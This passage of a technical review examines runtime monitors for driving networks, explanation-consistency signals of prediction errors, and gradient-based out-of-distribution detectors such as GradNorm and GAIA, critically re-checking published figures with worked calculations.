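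VisualBackProp, a saliency method, averages the channels in each convolutional layer. It enlarges the last layer's average, multiplies it by the average from the layer before, and repeats this until it reaches the input image. Areas are bright where every layer responded strongly. The calculation leaves out the final layers, which turn these responses into a steering angle, so a bright area may have had little effect on the steering.

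A second network of the same design received only the saliency map and learned to predict the difference between PilotNet's steering angle and the recorded one. Mohseni and colleagues treated an error above 5° as unsafe. On frames with steering angles of up to 30°, the network trained on saliency maps caught 42% of unsafe errors, compared with 18% for a version trained on camera images. Its lead narrowed for angles of 30° to 60°, where it caught 56% and the camera version caught 51%. Both versions caught 68% on sharper turns.

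Mohseni and colleagues don't report false alarms, so some of the difference could come from a predictor that warns more often. They did find that saliency maps gave more accurate estimates of the error. But they didn't compare the maps with an uncertainty estimate, so the experiment shows only that the maps were more useful than raw images.

### SelfOracle and ThirdEye

The second network needs examples of steering errors for training, but SelfOracle, the monitor that Stocco and Calzana built, needs only recordings of normal driving. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. An autoencoder trained on sunny roads reconstructs sunny roads well and snowy ones badly. The suspicion score is the average squared difference between the original and reconstructed pixels.

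To set the alarm threshold, Stocco and Calzana fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the scores from normal driving. For one autoencoder, the fitted curve had a mean of 0.038, and allowing false alarms on 1% of normal images puts the threshold at about 0.065. In their simulations, SelfOracle predicted 77% of failures, up to six seconds ahead.

SelfOracle receives no information from the steering network. If a badly trained network misses a bend on a sunny day, the camera images may look normal until the car has left the road. In *ThirdEye*, Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) tried to catch such failures by monitoring attribution maps, which they call attention maps.

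ThirdEye makes 20 noisy copies of each camera image and computes how sensitive the steering angle is to every pixel in each copy. It then averages the 20 sensitivity maps into one heatmap to reduce random variation, a method called SmoothGrad. During normal driving, the bright areas of the heatmap tend to follow the edges of the lane. In an example from shortly before a failure, much of the brightness had moved to the background.

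ThirdEye can turn the map into a suspicion score in three ways:

- The simplest score is the average pixel value. Stocco and colleagues expected attribution to become fainter and more scattered before a failure, which would lower the average, yet the alarm sounds when the score is high. A scattered map could have a higher average if every map were scaled to the same maximum, but the paper doesn't explain the direction.
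- The second score measures the change from one frame to the next. The printed formula subtracts the old map from the new one and averages the differences, including their signs. If attribution in a four-pixel map moved from (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0.2, 0.8), the result would be zero. Averaging absolute differences would give 0.5. The paper describes the scores as strictly positive, so the software probably does this.
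- The third score applies SelfOracle's method to the maps. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct maps from normal driving, and its reconstruction error is the score.

ThirdEye then takes the highest score within a window of about one second and warns if that score exceeds a threshold that allows 5% false alarms in normal driving. Using the average score instead worked much worse.

In tests with 349 simulated failures, the frame-to-frame score detected 99% and SelfOracle detected 86%. Precision, the share of warnings that were correct, was 44% for ThirdEye and 31% for SelfOracle. Stocco and colleagues combined precision P and recall R (the share of failures detected) into one number that gives more weight to recall:

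F3 = 10PR / (9P + R)

ThirdEye's average F3 was 85%, against 57% for SelfOracle. SelfOracle's figure looks too low. For extreme weather, the paper reports a precision of 23%, a recall of 87% and an F3 of 33% for SelfOracle, but the F3 formula gives 68% for that precision and recall. Averaging over separate simulations could explain some of the difference, though the formula closely matches the other results. If 68% is correct, SelfOracle's overall average would be about 69%, still well below ThirdEye's.

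### The comparison with uncertainty estimates

Stocco and colleagues did not test uncertainty estimates, which they considered too slow and too difficult to add to an existing network. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) tested two such estimates in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*.

The first, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network many times with a different random set of units switched off each time. The second, a deep ensemble, runs several separately trained networks. Both use the spread of the predicted angles as the suspicion score. Suppose five networks predict 3.8°, 3.9°, 4.0°, 4.1° and 4.2° for one image, and −2°, 1°, 5°, 7° and 9° for another. The average is 4° for both images, but the standard deviation is 0.14° for the first and 4° for the second.

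Grewal and colleagues used DAVE-2 in the Udacity driving simulator, with the car travelling at 30 miles per hour. All the networks had learned to drive in sunshine. The 265 failures came from three sources:

- extreme weather, which combined rain, snow or fog with large changes in light
- milder weather, with rain, snow or fog but no such changes in light
- faulty networks driving in sunshine, which had deliberately introduced defects such as wrongly labelled training data

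The monitors had to give a warning in a window one, two or three seconds before the car left the road. The table averages the results over these three windows. The last two columns also average over the three sources of failure.

| Monitor | F3, extreme weather | F3, milder weather | F3, faulty networks | Failures detected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 66% | 47% | 84% | 88% | 24% |
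| SelfOracle | 92% | 76% | 57% | 79% | 60% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 71% | 67% | 90% | 92% | 37% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 87% | 89% | 93% | 94% | 78% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 90% | 93% | 94% | 96% |

Of the monitors in the table, the ensemble of 50 did best in both kinds of weather and tied with the ensemble of five on faulty networks. An ensemble of ten, not shown in the table, did slightly better than both in milder weather (93%) and on faulty networks (95%). The ensemble of five did better than ThirdEye in every condition and worse than SelfOracle only in extreme weather. ThirdEye did better than SelfOracle only on faulty networks, the kind of failure Stocco and colleagues designed it for.

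ThirdEye's main weakness was false alarms. It detected 82% of failures three seconds ahead, almost as many as the ensemble of five (84%), but only 24% of its warnings were correct, compared with 71% for the ensemble. F3 partly obscures this difference because it weights recall heavily. If 20% of the test windows came before failures, a monitor that always raised an alarm would have an F3 of 71%.

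Grewal and colleagues report false alarms only as precision, which depends on the mix of failures and normal driving in the test. Precision doesn't show how many false alarms a driver should expect per hour.

Grewal and colleagues gave the uncertainty methods an advantage by reporting the best of many ensemble sizes and dropout settings, while testing only one existing configuration each of ThirdEye and SelfOracle. They also used the test results to choose the best threshold for every monitor, so all the scores are somewhat inflated.

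It is also unclear whether the ensembles measured the faulty networks' own uncertainty. The failures came from existing recordings, while the ensembles consisted of newly trained networks that could drive several laps without leaving the road. Grewal and colleagues don't describe giving these networks the same defects. The ensembles therefore seem to have detected situations in which several networks that drive well would steer differently from one another, rather than uncertainty in the faulty network.

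The study also reversed the earlier ranking of the two older monitors. ThirdEye's average F3 fell from 85% in the earlier study to 66%, while SelfOracle's rose from 57% to 75%. Grewal and colleagues matched the length of each window to the simulation's frame rate instead of using a fixed 15 frames, and they allowed SelfOracle fewer false alarms in normal driving. A ranking that changes with such choices is weak evidence that either monitor is better, although ThirdEye did better on faulty networks in both studies.

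Neither study measured what a heatmap adds to an uncertainty estimate. Grewal and colleagues argue that combining ThirdEye with Monte Carlo dropout would not beat ensembles because it would require more computation. But the amount of computation doesn't affect whether the two monitors miss different failures.

### The cost of a heatmap for every frame

Without a graphics card, the ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds per image, the ensemble of 50 17.7, SelfOracle 12.8, and Monte Carlo dropout with 32 runs 13.6. ThirdEye was 105 times slower than deep ensembles. If that comparison is with the ensemble of five, ThirdEye needed about 260 milliseconds per image.

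In Stocco and Calzana's experiments, the simulator recorded 10 to 13 images per second, which leaves at most 100 milliseconds to process each one. ThirdEye would fall behind unless it skipped images. At 30 miles per hour, the car travels 3.5 metres in 260 milliseconds.

Better software or a graphics card could probably narrow this gap. SmoothGrad runs the network forwards and backwards on 20 copies of the image, which might take as much computation as 40 to 60 ordinary predictions. The ensemble needs five, so the difference in computation accounts for a factor of roughly 8 to 12, much less than 105.

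Ensembles needed little computing power and memory partly because DAVE-2 is tiny. Each copy takes up about 4.7 megabytes, and 50 copies ran in 1.37 gigabytes of memory, compared with 7.3 gigabytes for ThirdEye. Running five copies of a large modern driving system would require far more resources.

### Monitors from 2025 and 2026

Recent monitors mostly work with systems that detect other road users and plan a path, which provide much more information than a single steering angle. RiskMonitor (2025), for example, predicts collisions from a planner's internal representations of the car's own route and other road users' movements.

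*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) monitors Baidu Apollo, a complete driving system, in simulation. It uses detected obstacles, their predicted paths, the car's planned path and its control commands over the last ten frames to estimate the risk of a collision within three seconds. With a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it flagged 76.3% of dangerous frames at an intersection, against 52.5% for SelfOracle. On a highway where other cars cut in, the figures were 47.0% and 30.6%. Each estimate took 6.26 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

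Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, monitor a driving network's internal features for nearby road users, the car itself and the map. A simple linear model gives each feature vector a risk score, and the monitor combines the scores so that averaging doesn't hide one very dangerous object. On a planner called DriveTransformer, the monitor predicted failures within two seconds with an AUROC of 0.833, compared with 0.715 for a simpler score based on how much the car's plans and controls had recently changed. The monitor added 2.67% to the running time. But with thresholds fixed in advance, it warned of 43.7% of failures on that planner, while the simpler score warned of 60.1%.

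Internal features may also duplicate what the system's outputs already show. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested this on the planner VAD in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*. They counted a plan as a failure if it differed from a human driver's path by more than 2 metres on average. A monitor using internal features had an AUROC of 0.868, while one using the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924. Combining all of these gave 0.917. Internal features also added no measurable improvement to predictions of contact with the edge of the road, although the simpler monitor had no map.

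None of these three 2026 studies tests heatmaps. Cheng and colleagues mention attention maps as earlier work, but the older learned monitor they compare with is SelfOracle. A heatmap monitor for a current planner would need to pass the test that Advani and colleagues applied to internal features, both on straight roads alone and in turns alone. In their data, the driving command alone predicted heading errors with an AUROC of 0.795, because such errors were common in turns and rare on straight roads. Within sharp turns, every monitor performed close to chance.

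## Agreement between explanations as a sign of a correct prediction

ThirdEye's most successful score measured how much a heatmap changed from one camera frame to the next. Researchers can apply a similar check to a single prediction by computing its explanation more than once and comparing the results. They hope that a prediction with a stable explanation rests on solid evidence and is more likely to be right. They have compared explanations under four kinds of change.

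| What changes | Usual measure of agreement | What disagreement could mean besides an error |
|---|---|---|
| The input, slightly | Spread of each attribution, overlap of the top features | Noise in the attribution method |
| The explanation method | Rank correlation, overlap of highlighted areas | The methods measure different things |
| The model, after retraining or a switch to another type | Rank correlation | Correlated features, or several equally accurate models |
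| The wording, when a language model writes several explanations | Whether they lead to the same answer, and whether they follow from the question (entailment) | Random word choice, or several valid lines of reasoning |

### How the measure affects the result

*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) gives an example in which two methods explain why a classifier calls the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great" positive. One method gives "great" an attribution score of 1.00 and the other gives it 0.80. Both score the other six words between 0.01 and 0.06, but rank them in opposite orders.

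Kendall's rank correlation is the share of word pairs that both methods put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Here, 6 of the 21 pairs match and 15 are reversed, so the correlation is −0.43. The methods' top-three lists also overlap little, sharing only "great" out of five different words. But Pearson correlation, which compares the attributions themselves, is 0.99. Both methods attribute the prediction almost entirely to "great", so a detector that used rank correlation would flag this prediction because of differences among words that barely matter.

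However, measures based on size can miss real changes. Hwang, Lee and colleagues compared repeated SHAP runs on a large credit dataset in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026). The straight-line distance between two runs almost never exceeded a reference level from simulated random attributions. But for one neural network, the difference between the lists of top three features exceeded its own reference level in 49% of comparisons.

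### Disagreement without a mistake

Hwang and colleagues use the term "explanation multiplicity" for the different explanations one method can produce for the same case. In their example, a classifier confidently rejects a loan application. For the same model, applicant and prediction, one SHAP run highlights the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, while another highlights savings, the checking account and credit history. SHAP fills in "missing" features with values from a sample of other applicants, and a different sample gives different attributions. On the large credit dataset, the most important feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons.

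Explanations generally varied more for uncertain predictions, so their instability would partly duplicate the confidence score. But on the large credit dataset, several models' explanations varied more for confident predictions. Hwang and colleagues suggest that attributions for confident predictions can be small and close together, so a little noise changes their order.

More stable explanations aren't necessarily more accurate. When SHAP used a few cluster averages instead of a random sample of applicants, its runs agreed with each other much more. But their top-three lists often differed from the ones it produced with the full training data.

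Two explanation methods can also disagree because they measure different things, as the gradient and the contribution did in the earlier investment example. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only if the methods use the same baseline, path from baseline to input, way of altering inputs, and rule for the model's output when features are missing. Few comparisons meet these conditions.

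Correlated features can cause two models' explanations to disagree even when the attributions are exact. Suppose a dataset records height in both centimetres and inches, and one model uses only the first column while another uses only the second. They make identical predictions, but their top features never match.

### Agreement across models

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often models that make the same prediction explain it differently. The study trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, then compared their SHAP values on cases where all five predicted the same class. The rank correlation between two models' SHAP values was below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons. It averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

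One reason is that a linear model can't represent interactions between features. Its SHAP value for feature j is

φ_j = w_j (x_j − average of x_j)

where w_j is the feature's weight. No other feature appears in the formula. A tree can learn that experience raises income mainly for people with a degree, so its attribution for experience depends on education. Both models may still predict the same income class for most people.

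Retraining the same type of model can also change its explanations. In a separate comparison, neural networks' explanations had an average rank correlation of only 0.552 with one another. Explanations from XGBoost models trained with different random seeds agreed perfectly, but XGBoost's default settings involve no random choices, so the second model was probably a copy of the first.

Thackshanaramana turns agreement into a reliability score for each case, the average rank correlation ρ over all pairs of k models:

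R(x) = 2 / (k(k − 1)) × Σ ρ(φ_a, φ_b), with the sum over all pairs of models a and b

The study tested the score, R, by computing it from four models and checking whether the fifth model's explanation agreed. It agreed in 89.2% of cases when R was above 0.7, but in only 34.1%, barely more than chance, when R was below 0.5. The thresholds were chosen on the same datasets, so the gap may be smaller on others.

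These percentages measure agreement between explanations, not accuracy. A high score means that another model would probably give a similar explanation, but both models could be wrong for the same reason. The test included only cases where all five models chose the same one of two classes, so they were either all right or all wrong. Comparing R between these two groups would show whether R detects errors, and combining it with the models' average confidence would show whether it adds information. Thackshanaramana reports neither analysis.

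### Direct tests against confidence

Few studies test whether explanation consistency improves on maximum softmax probability (MSP). Bitew, Almaw and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this in *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation*. They averaged the probabilities of six networks to identify malaria species in small crops of blood smear images. For each crop, they made Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP maps and kept the brightest quarter of each map. A method "supported" the prediction if the overlap between this area and the annotated box around the parasite was at least half of their combined area.

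Accuracy rose from 73.8% when no method supported the prediction to 89.5% when all three did. Adding the number of supporting methods to the maximum probability raised the AUROC for detecting errors by 0.024 (95% interval 0.008 to 0.041). This gain is larger than the one from enrichment for flagged findings on chest X-rays, although the held-out test covered only 60 images from one public source.

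The count measures how many maps agree with the annotation, not with each other, so three maps that all highlight the same irrelevant stain would get a count of zero. A clinic would also have no annotated box for a new smear, though it could try the box drawn by the system's own parasite detector.

The size of the parasite may explain some of the gain. The brightest quarter of a map can match a box closely enough to count only if the box covers between 12.5% and 50% of the crop. So the count depends partly on the parasite's apparent size, and that size could affect accuracy for other reasons. Adding box size to the confidence model would test this.

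Results from text classifiers suggest the opposite. Jukić and colleagues grouped examples by how the model had behaved on them during training. Explanation methods agreed less on easy-to-learn examples than on ambiguous ones, so a detector that treated disagreement as a warning could flag the safer predictions. Agreement can also rise with little change in accuracy. Training one network to keep its internal representations of different words apart raised the average Pearson correlation between methods from 0.52 to 0.98 on a set of questions, but networks trained this way generally classified text about as well as before.

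There is even less evidence on whether predictions are more often wrong when their maps change under small alterations to the input. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) adds noise to an input, recomputes its map and measures how much each attribution varies. It uses the results to produce steadier maps, not to detect wrong predictions. It also shows that an attacker can change a map completely without changing the prediction, so an unstable map may be a sign that someone tampered only with the explanation. In the skin-image study by Shakir and colleagues, average map stability barely changed while accuracy fell sharply.

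### Attribution-based confidence

An older method, from *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (Jha, Raj and colleagues, 2019), uses attributions to decide how to test a prediction. It is based on the observation that a wrong prediction often depends on a small group of features. In one of the paper's examples, a sticker makes a network label a sailing boat as a banana. Hiding the pixels with the highest attribution often restores the correct label, while doing the same to the original photograph leaves its label unchanged.

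The method has four steps:

1. Compute the attribution A_j of every feature x_j.
2. Give each feature a probability of being changed, P_j = |A_j / x_j| / Σ_k |A_k / x_k|.
3. Make many copies of the input, setting features to a baseline value, such as black, according to these probabilities.
4. Run the model on the copies. The confidence score is the share that keep the original label.

Suppose three pixels have brightness 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and attributions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The ratios A_j / x_j are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, which become probabilities of 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14 when divided by their sum. Dividing attribution by brightness converts a pixel's contribution into a sensitivity. With integrated gradients and an all-black baseline, this ratio is the average gradient along the path from the baseline to the image. If 70 of 100 copies keep the label, the confidence is 0.70.

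The probabilities sum to one, so the procedure as printed would change about one pixel per copy, which would rarely affect a photograph. The boat example hides up to 4% of the top attributions, so the software probably changes more pixels.

In Jha and colleagues' tests of a network trained on handwritten digits, the score exceeded 0.85 for 70% of digits, 19% of clothing pictures and 26% of images of letters. A threshold of 0.85 would therefore reject most of the unfamiliar images, but also 30% of the digits. Scores were also low for most of the attacked photographs. The tests included only one confidence baseline, a calibrated scaling model, and used it only on rotated digits. The paper gives no AUROC for comparison with MSP.

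This score uses attributions, but it measures the stability of the label, not of the explanation. Kalita and Singh found that label stability under ordinary image changes added no useful information beyond confidence on clean images. Changes aimed at the most influential pixels might do better, but that would need a separate test.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a safety report for the British defence laboratory Dstl, found that the score may also miss unfamiliar inputs. This can happen if the prediction is stable around the input, or if the model gives the input and the baseline the same class. If a network labels both a black baseline image and a shoe "1", for example, blackening parts of the shoe may never change the label. They concluded that a system using this score would probably still need a separate check for unfamiliar conditions.

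### Written explanations from a language model

A language model can write an explanation before it answers. This text is not an attribution map, and it may not reflect what determined the answer. It can still help estimate confidence if explanations of a correct answer tend to be more plausible or lead to the same answer more often.

Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, sample five explanations for a multiple-choice question. For each explanation e_n, the model estimates the probability ρ_n that the explanation follows logically from the question. The model then reads the question q with that explanation and gives a probability for each answer a. The confidence in an answer is the weighted average

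confidence(a) = Σ_n ρ_n · p(a | q, e_n) / Σ_n ρ_n

Suppose three explanations give answer A probabilities of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.05, and their entailment probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The plain average for A is 0.62, but weighting by entailment probability raises it to 0.86 because the third explanation counts for little.

The table shows the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers on five sets of questions, including medicine, law and physics.

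| Confidence score | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with one answer | 0.610 | 0.671 |
| Confidence stated with several guesses | 0.619 | 0.731 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.742 | 0.797 |
| Agreement among five reasoned answers | 0.789 | 0.801 |
| Stable explanations | 0.800 | 0.859 |
| Stable explanations, step-by-step prompt | 0.802 | 0.852 |

The gain over simple agreement was small for GPT-3.5 and larger for GPT-4, but neither version of the method beat every baseline on all five sets. For GPT-4 on law questions, the step-by-step version scored 0.713, while simple agreement scored 0.768.

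Most of the benefit seems to come from averaging the answer probabilities rather than from weighting the explanations by entailment. In a test on GPT-3.5 that removed one component at a time, averaging without entailment weights gave a mean AUROC of 0.805 over the five sets, against 0.811 for the full method. Entailment weights without the answer probabilities gave 0.767. Accuracy also varied between versions, so they were not all detecting the same mistakes. Becker and Soatto did not combine their score with the original token probability to measure how much information their score adds.

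CISC, a related method by Taubenfeld and colleagues, weights each line of reasoning by the model's confidence in it. It matches or beats a simple majority vote with fewer samples, but it still depends on some samples reaching the right answer. If every explanation gives the same wrong answer a probability of at least 0.9, Becker and Soatto's confidence score will also be at least 0.9, whatever weights the explanations have.

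### Consistent answers that are wrong

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) measured how often models are consistently wrong. Despite its title, the study tested answers to finance questions, not verdicts from language models acting as judges. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered each question in its original form and in altered versions, such as ones with reordered options or translated text. Consistency scores could range from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning identical answers.

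Of 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 (60%) had a consistency of at least 0.8, compared with 89.7% of all answers. About 6% of consistent answers were wrong, against 34% of inconsistent ones. Inconsistency therefore does help identify errors, but at this threshold it misses most of them. Its AUROC as a yes-or-no warning is about 0.66.

A stricter threshold would hardly help, because a system that accepted only perfectly consistent answers would still accept about 58% of the errors. Zhang and colleagues report that 77.7% of the consistent errors were the same wrong answer in every version, although their threshold results imply that the share is closer to 96%.

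Asking a second model also helps less when both models tend to fail on the same items. Both models were consistently wrong on 159 of the 4,264 shared test items, which Zhang and colleagues put at 3.5 times the number expected from independent errors. They did not compare consistency with token probabilities, so the study doesn't show how many of these mistakes an ordinary confidence score would have caught.

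## Gradient and attribution scores for out-of-distribution images

Most of the scores discussed so far are meant to detect mistakes on inputs whose right answer is among the model's options. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) proposed GradNorm, a score that uses the network's gradients to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) images. GradNorm led to a dispute over whether gradients contain any information that the network's features and probabilities lack.

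GradNorm's gradients measure the effect of changing the network's weights, rather than the input or an internal feature, so GradNorm does not produce an attribution map. A later method, GAIA, uses the gradients that attribution maps are made from.

### How GradNorm works

GradNorm starts from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the softmax output p with a uniform distribution, which gives each of the C classes a probability of 1/C:

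D = −(1/C) Σ_c ln p_c − ln C

D is zero when the output is uniform and grows as the output concentrates on one class. Huang and colleagues expected familiar images to give more concentrated outputs, and therefore larger gradients of D.

Substituting the softmax formula for p_c gives

D = ln Σ_j exp(z_j) − (1/C) Σ_c z_c − ln C

A small rise in the logit z_j increases the first term at the rate p_j and the second at the rate 1/C, so the gradient of D with respect to z_j is p_j − 1/C. The last layer computes this logit as z_j = Σ_i h_i w_ij + b_j, where h is the feature vector, w_ij a weight and b_j a constant. The gradient for one weight is therefore

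∂D/∂w_ij = h_i (p_j − 1/C)

GradNorm adds up the absolute values of these gradients. Each is a feature multiplied by a term from the output, so the sum splits into two factors:

GradNorm = Σ_i |h_i| × Σ_j |p_j − 1/C| = U × V

U is the size of the feature vector, and V depends only on the output.

With four classes, 1/C is 0.25. A peaked prediction of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 gives V = 0.72 + 3 × 0.24 = 1.44, close to the maximum of 1.5. A nearly flat prediction of 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20 gives 0.30, and a completely flat one gives 0. If the peaked prediction has a feature size of 10, GradNorm is 14.4. An unfamiliar image might produce the same prediction with a feature size of 6, which lowers the score to 8.64. GradNorm can therefore flag a confident prediction that MSP would accept.

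V itself adds little to MSP. The gaps p_j − 1/C sum to zero, so V is twice the sum of the positive ones. If only the top class exceeds 1/C, V equals 2(MSP − 1/C) and ranks images exactly as MSP does. In a ten-class network, this always holds when MSP is above 0.9.

With the uniform target, U and V both tend to be larger for familiar images. If GradNorm instead used the predicted class as its target, as ordinary training uses the true class, V would be 2(1 − MSP). Familiar images would then tend to have a large U but a small V, and the two would partly cancel. Huang and colleagues tested this target and found that scores for familiar and OOD images overlapped heavily.

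The main test of GradNorm used a network trained on ImageNet and four sets of OOD photographs, showing species, scenes and textures outside ImageNet's classes. FPR95, here the share of OOD images wrongly accepted as in-distribution, averaged 76.96% for MSP, 71.03% for energy and 54.70% for GradNorm. GradNorm's rate was 16.33 percentage points lower than that of energy, the best existing method in the test. On a second network, GradNorm improved on the best existing method by 10.29 points.

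Neither factor alone accounts for the result, since FPR95 was 71.00% with only U and 73.18% with only V. Gradients from all the network's weights, for which the factorisation doesn't hold, gave an FPR95 of 69.35%, much worse than gradients from the last layer.

### Igoe and colleagues' objection

U × V uses only the features and probabilities from an ordinary forward pass, so it can be computed without gradients. In *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) argue that GradNorm works because it combines features with outputs. They tested this with a gradient-free score of the same form, replacing V with the energy score and reversing its sign so that higher values mean more familiar inputs.

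The table gives average AUROCs. The small tests use networks trained on handwritten digits, house numbers or CIFAR-10, with the other two datasets as OOD images. The ImageNet tests use the same type of network and the same four sources of OOD images as Huang and colleagues did.

| Score | Six small tests | Four ImageNet tests |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.932 | 0.792 |
| Energy | 0.910 | 0.827 |
| V alone | 0.935 | 0.816 |
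| GradNorm, U × V | 0.906 | 0.864 |
| U × energy | 0.896 | 0.879 |

On ImageNet, U × energy beat GradNorm on all four sets of OOD images. Changing the formula for feature size raised U × energy's average to 0.917, but Igoe and colleagues chose that formula using the test images, so the figure is optimistic.

On the small tests, V did better without the feature size, U, but the effect of U varied with the data. Including U raised AUROC from 0.948 to 0.995 when a CIFAR-10 network received house numbers, but lowered it from 0.811 to 0.735 when a house-number network received handwritten digits.

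Igoe and colleagues also tested their own gradient score, ExGrad, which averages the gradient's size over the classes, weighted by their predicted probabilities. Its AUROC was 0.925 on the small tests but only 0.694 on ImageNet, a drop they found hard to explain. One likely cause is that ExGrad multiplies U by a factor that rises with uncertainty, so its two parts conflict, as GradNorm's would if its target were the predicted class.

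Another argument for using gradients is that an unfamiliar image would require the network to learn new features, which should produce large gradients in its earlier layers. Igoe and colleagues tested this with a score based on fitting the new image together with one training image from each class. The score had an average AUROC of 0.787 with gradients from the whole network and 0.925 with gradients from the last layer, which they took as evidence against the argument.

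That gap comes entirely from the CIFAR-10 network, where whole-network gradients did no better than guessing. On the other four tests, the averages were 0.929 for the whole network and 0.928 for the last layer, so the experiment is weak evidence that earlier layers contribute nothing. The case against GradNorm itself is much stronger because it rests on an exact identity.

### GAIA

In *GAIA*, Chen and colleagues (2023) use gradients from inside the network. They noticed that attribution maps for OOD images looked messy and turned two features of this messiness into scores. Both scores use the network's feature maps, in which each channel is a grid of W × H cells.

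The first score, GAIA-Z, measures what they call zero-deflation abnormality. For channel k, it is the share of cells whose gradient is not zero:

Z_k = (number of cells with ∂S_c/∂A_ij ≠ 0) / (W × H)

The gradient ∂S_c/∂A_ij measures how S_c, the logit of the predicted class, changes with A_ij, the value in one cell of a channel. The score is the share of these gradients that are not zero. If a 2 × 2 channel has gradients of 0.4, −0.2, 0 and 0.2, the score is 0.75 because three of the four are non-zero. In a reliable explanation, features that play no part in the prediction should receive zero attribution. Chen and colleagues found far fewer zero gradients for out-of-distribution images than for familiar ones.

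The second score, GAIA-A, measures channel-wise average abnormality. Grad-CAM weights each channel by its average gradient, and these averages had more extreme values for OOD images. GAIA-A computes

a_k = |average inner gradient in channel k| / √|average output gradient|

The inner gradients measure how a channel affects the network's last feature map. The output gradients measure how that last map affects Σ_c ln p_c, the sum of the log probabilities of all classes. If the four numbers above are inner gradients, their average is 0.1. With an average output gradient of 0.04, a_k is then 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. Chen and colleagues use a ratio because the two kinds of gradient move in opposite directions when an image is OOD.

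Each version squares the values for all channels and layers, adds them up and takes the square root. A high result suggests an out-of-distribution image. Neither version needs training data or tuning.

The table shows average FPR95. The ReAct detector caps the network's largest activations, and the ASH detector removes the weaker ones.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
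| MSP | 50.6% | 82.8% | 77.0% |
| GradNorm | 64.3% | 86.3% | 54.7% |
| ReAct | 26.8% | 74.5% | 57.7% |
| ASH | 26.4% | 80.7% | 32.2% |
| GAIA-Z | 3.3% | 29.1% | 52.9% |
| GAIA-A | 12.7% | 69.0% | 37.4% |

GAIA-Z beat the best older method by 23.10 points on CIFAR-10 and 45.41 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, GAIA-A beat GradNorm by 17.28 points but did worse than ASH, which Chen and colleagues had tuned for its best result.

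The averages hide large differences between types of image. With another CIFAR-100 network, GAIA-Z had an AUROC of 0.972 on house numbers but only 0.734 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs of objects, where MSP had 0.778. On ImageNet, it failed to flag 11.3% of texture images but 65.1% of species photographs, slightly more than MSP did. Chen and colleagues also report that GAIA works less well on vision transformers.

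### Whether the objection reaches GAIA

Igoe and colleagues' argument applies to one part of GAIA-A, the output gradients. The sum Σ_c ln p_c equals −C(D + ln C), where D is the divergence that GradNorm uses, so the output gradients are GradNorm's gradients taken with respect to features instead of weights, multiplied by a constant. In a network that averages its last feature map and then applies one linear layer, these gradients depend only on the probabilities and the fixed weights, so computing them doesn't require a backward pass.

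The inner gradients don't reduce to the output in this way, because they depend on which units in the intermediate layers are active for a given image. On ImageNet, using both kinds of gradients gave an AUROC of 0.919, compared with 0.845 for the output gradients alone and 0.846 for the inner gradients alone.

It is less clear whether this information requires gradients. Many networks use units that output zero when their input is negative, and the gradient through such a unit is then zero too. The share of non-zero gradients may largely reflect how many units are active, which can be counted from a forward pass alone. Chen and colleagues' main comparisons don't include this count, the natural gradient-free baseline for GAIA-Z. ASH's lead on ImageNet shows that a detector can perform well using only activations.

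GAIA-A also gains much of its accuracy by departing from ordinary explanations. When Chen and colleagues used only the predicted class's gradients, as Grad-CAM does, AUROC fell to 0.781, slightly below MSP's 0.793, although FPR95 was better than MSP's (71.0% against 77.0%). This may be partly because Grad-CAM's weights can be uninformative in the last layer. In a network that averages its final grid, as in the chest X-ray study, that layer's channel weights are the same for every image with the same predicted class.

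### Artificial labels and gradient directions

GradNorm's uniform target is one kind of artificial label. In *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis*, Lee, Lehman and colleagues (2023) instead use labels that combine several classes. They measure how much the network would have to change to fit such a label, expecting unfamiliar images to require larger changes. Their reported AUROC gains over earlier methods were at most 2.7 points for OOD images, compared with up to 19.8 for adversarial images and 35.6 for corrupted ones.

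Other methods use the direction of the gradient as well as its size. Because a network can have millions of weights, *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reduces the full gradient to the few directions in which training gradients vary most, then feeds the result to existing detectors. On ImageNet, an ensemble of scores lowered FPR95 to 19.55%, 11.15 points below the best earlier method. The best single version reached 23.03%.

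Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, discard size altogether. They find the directions that best describe the average gradients of the training classes, then compute how much of a new image's gradient lies along them:

s = (length of the part along those directions) / (total length)

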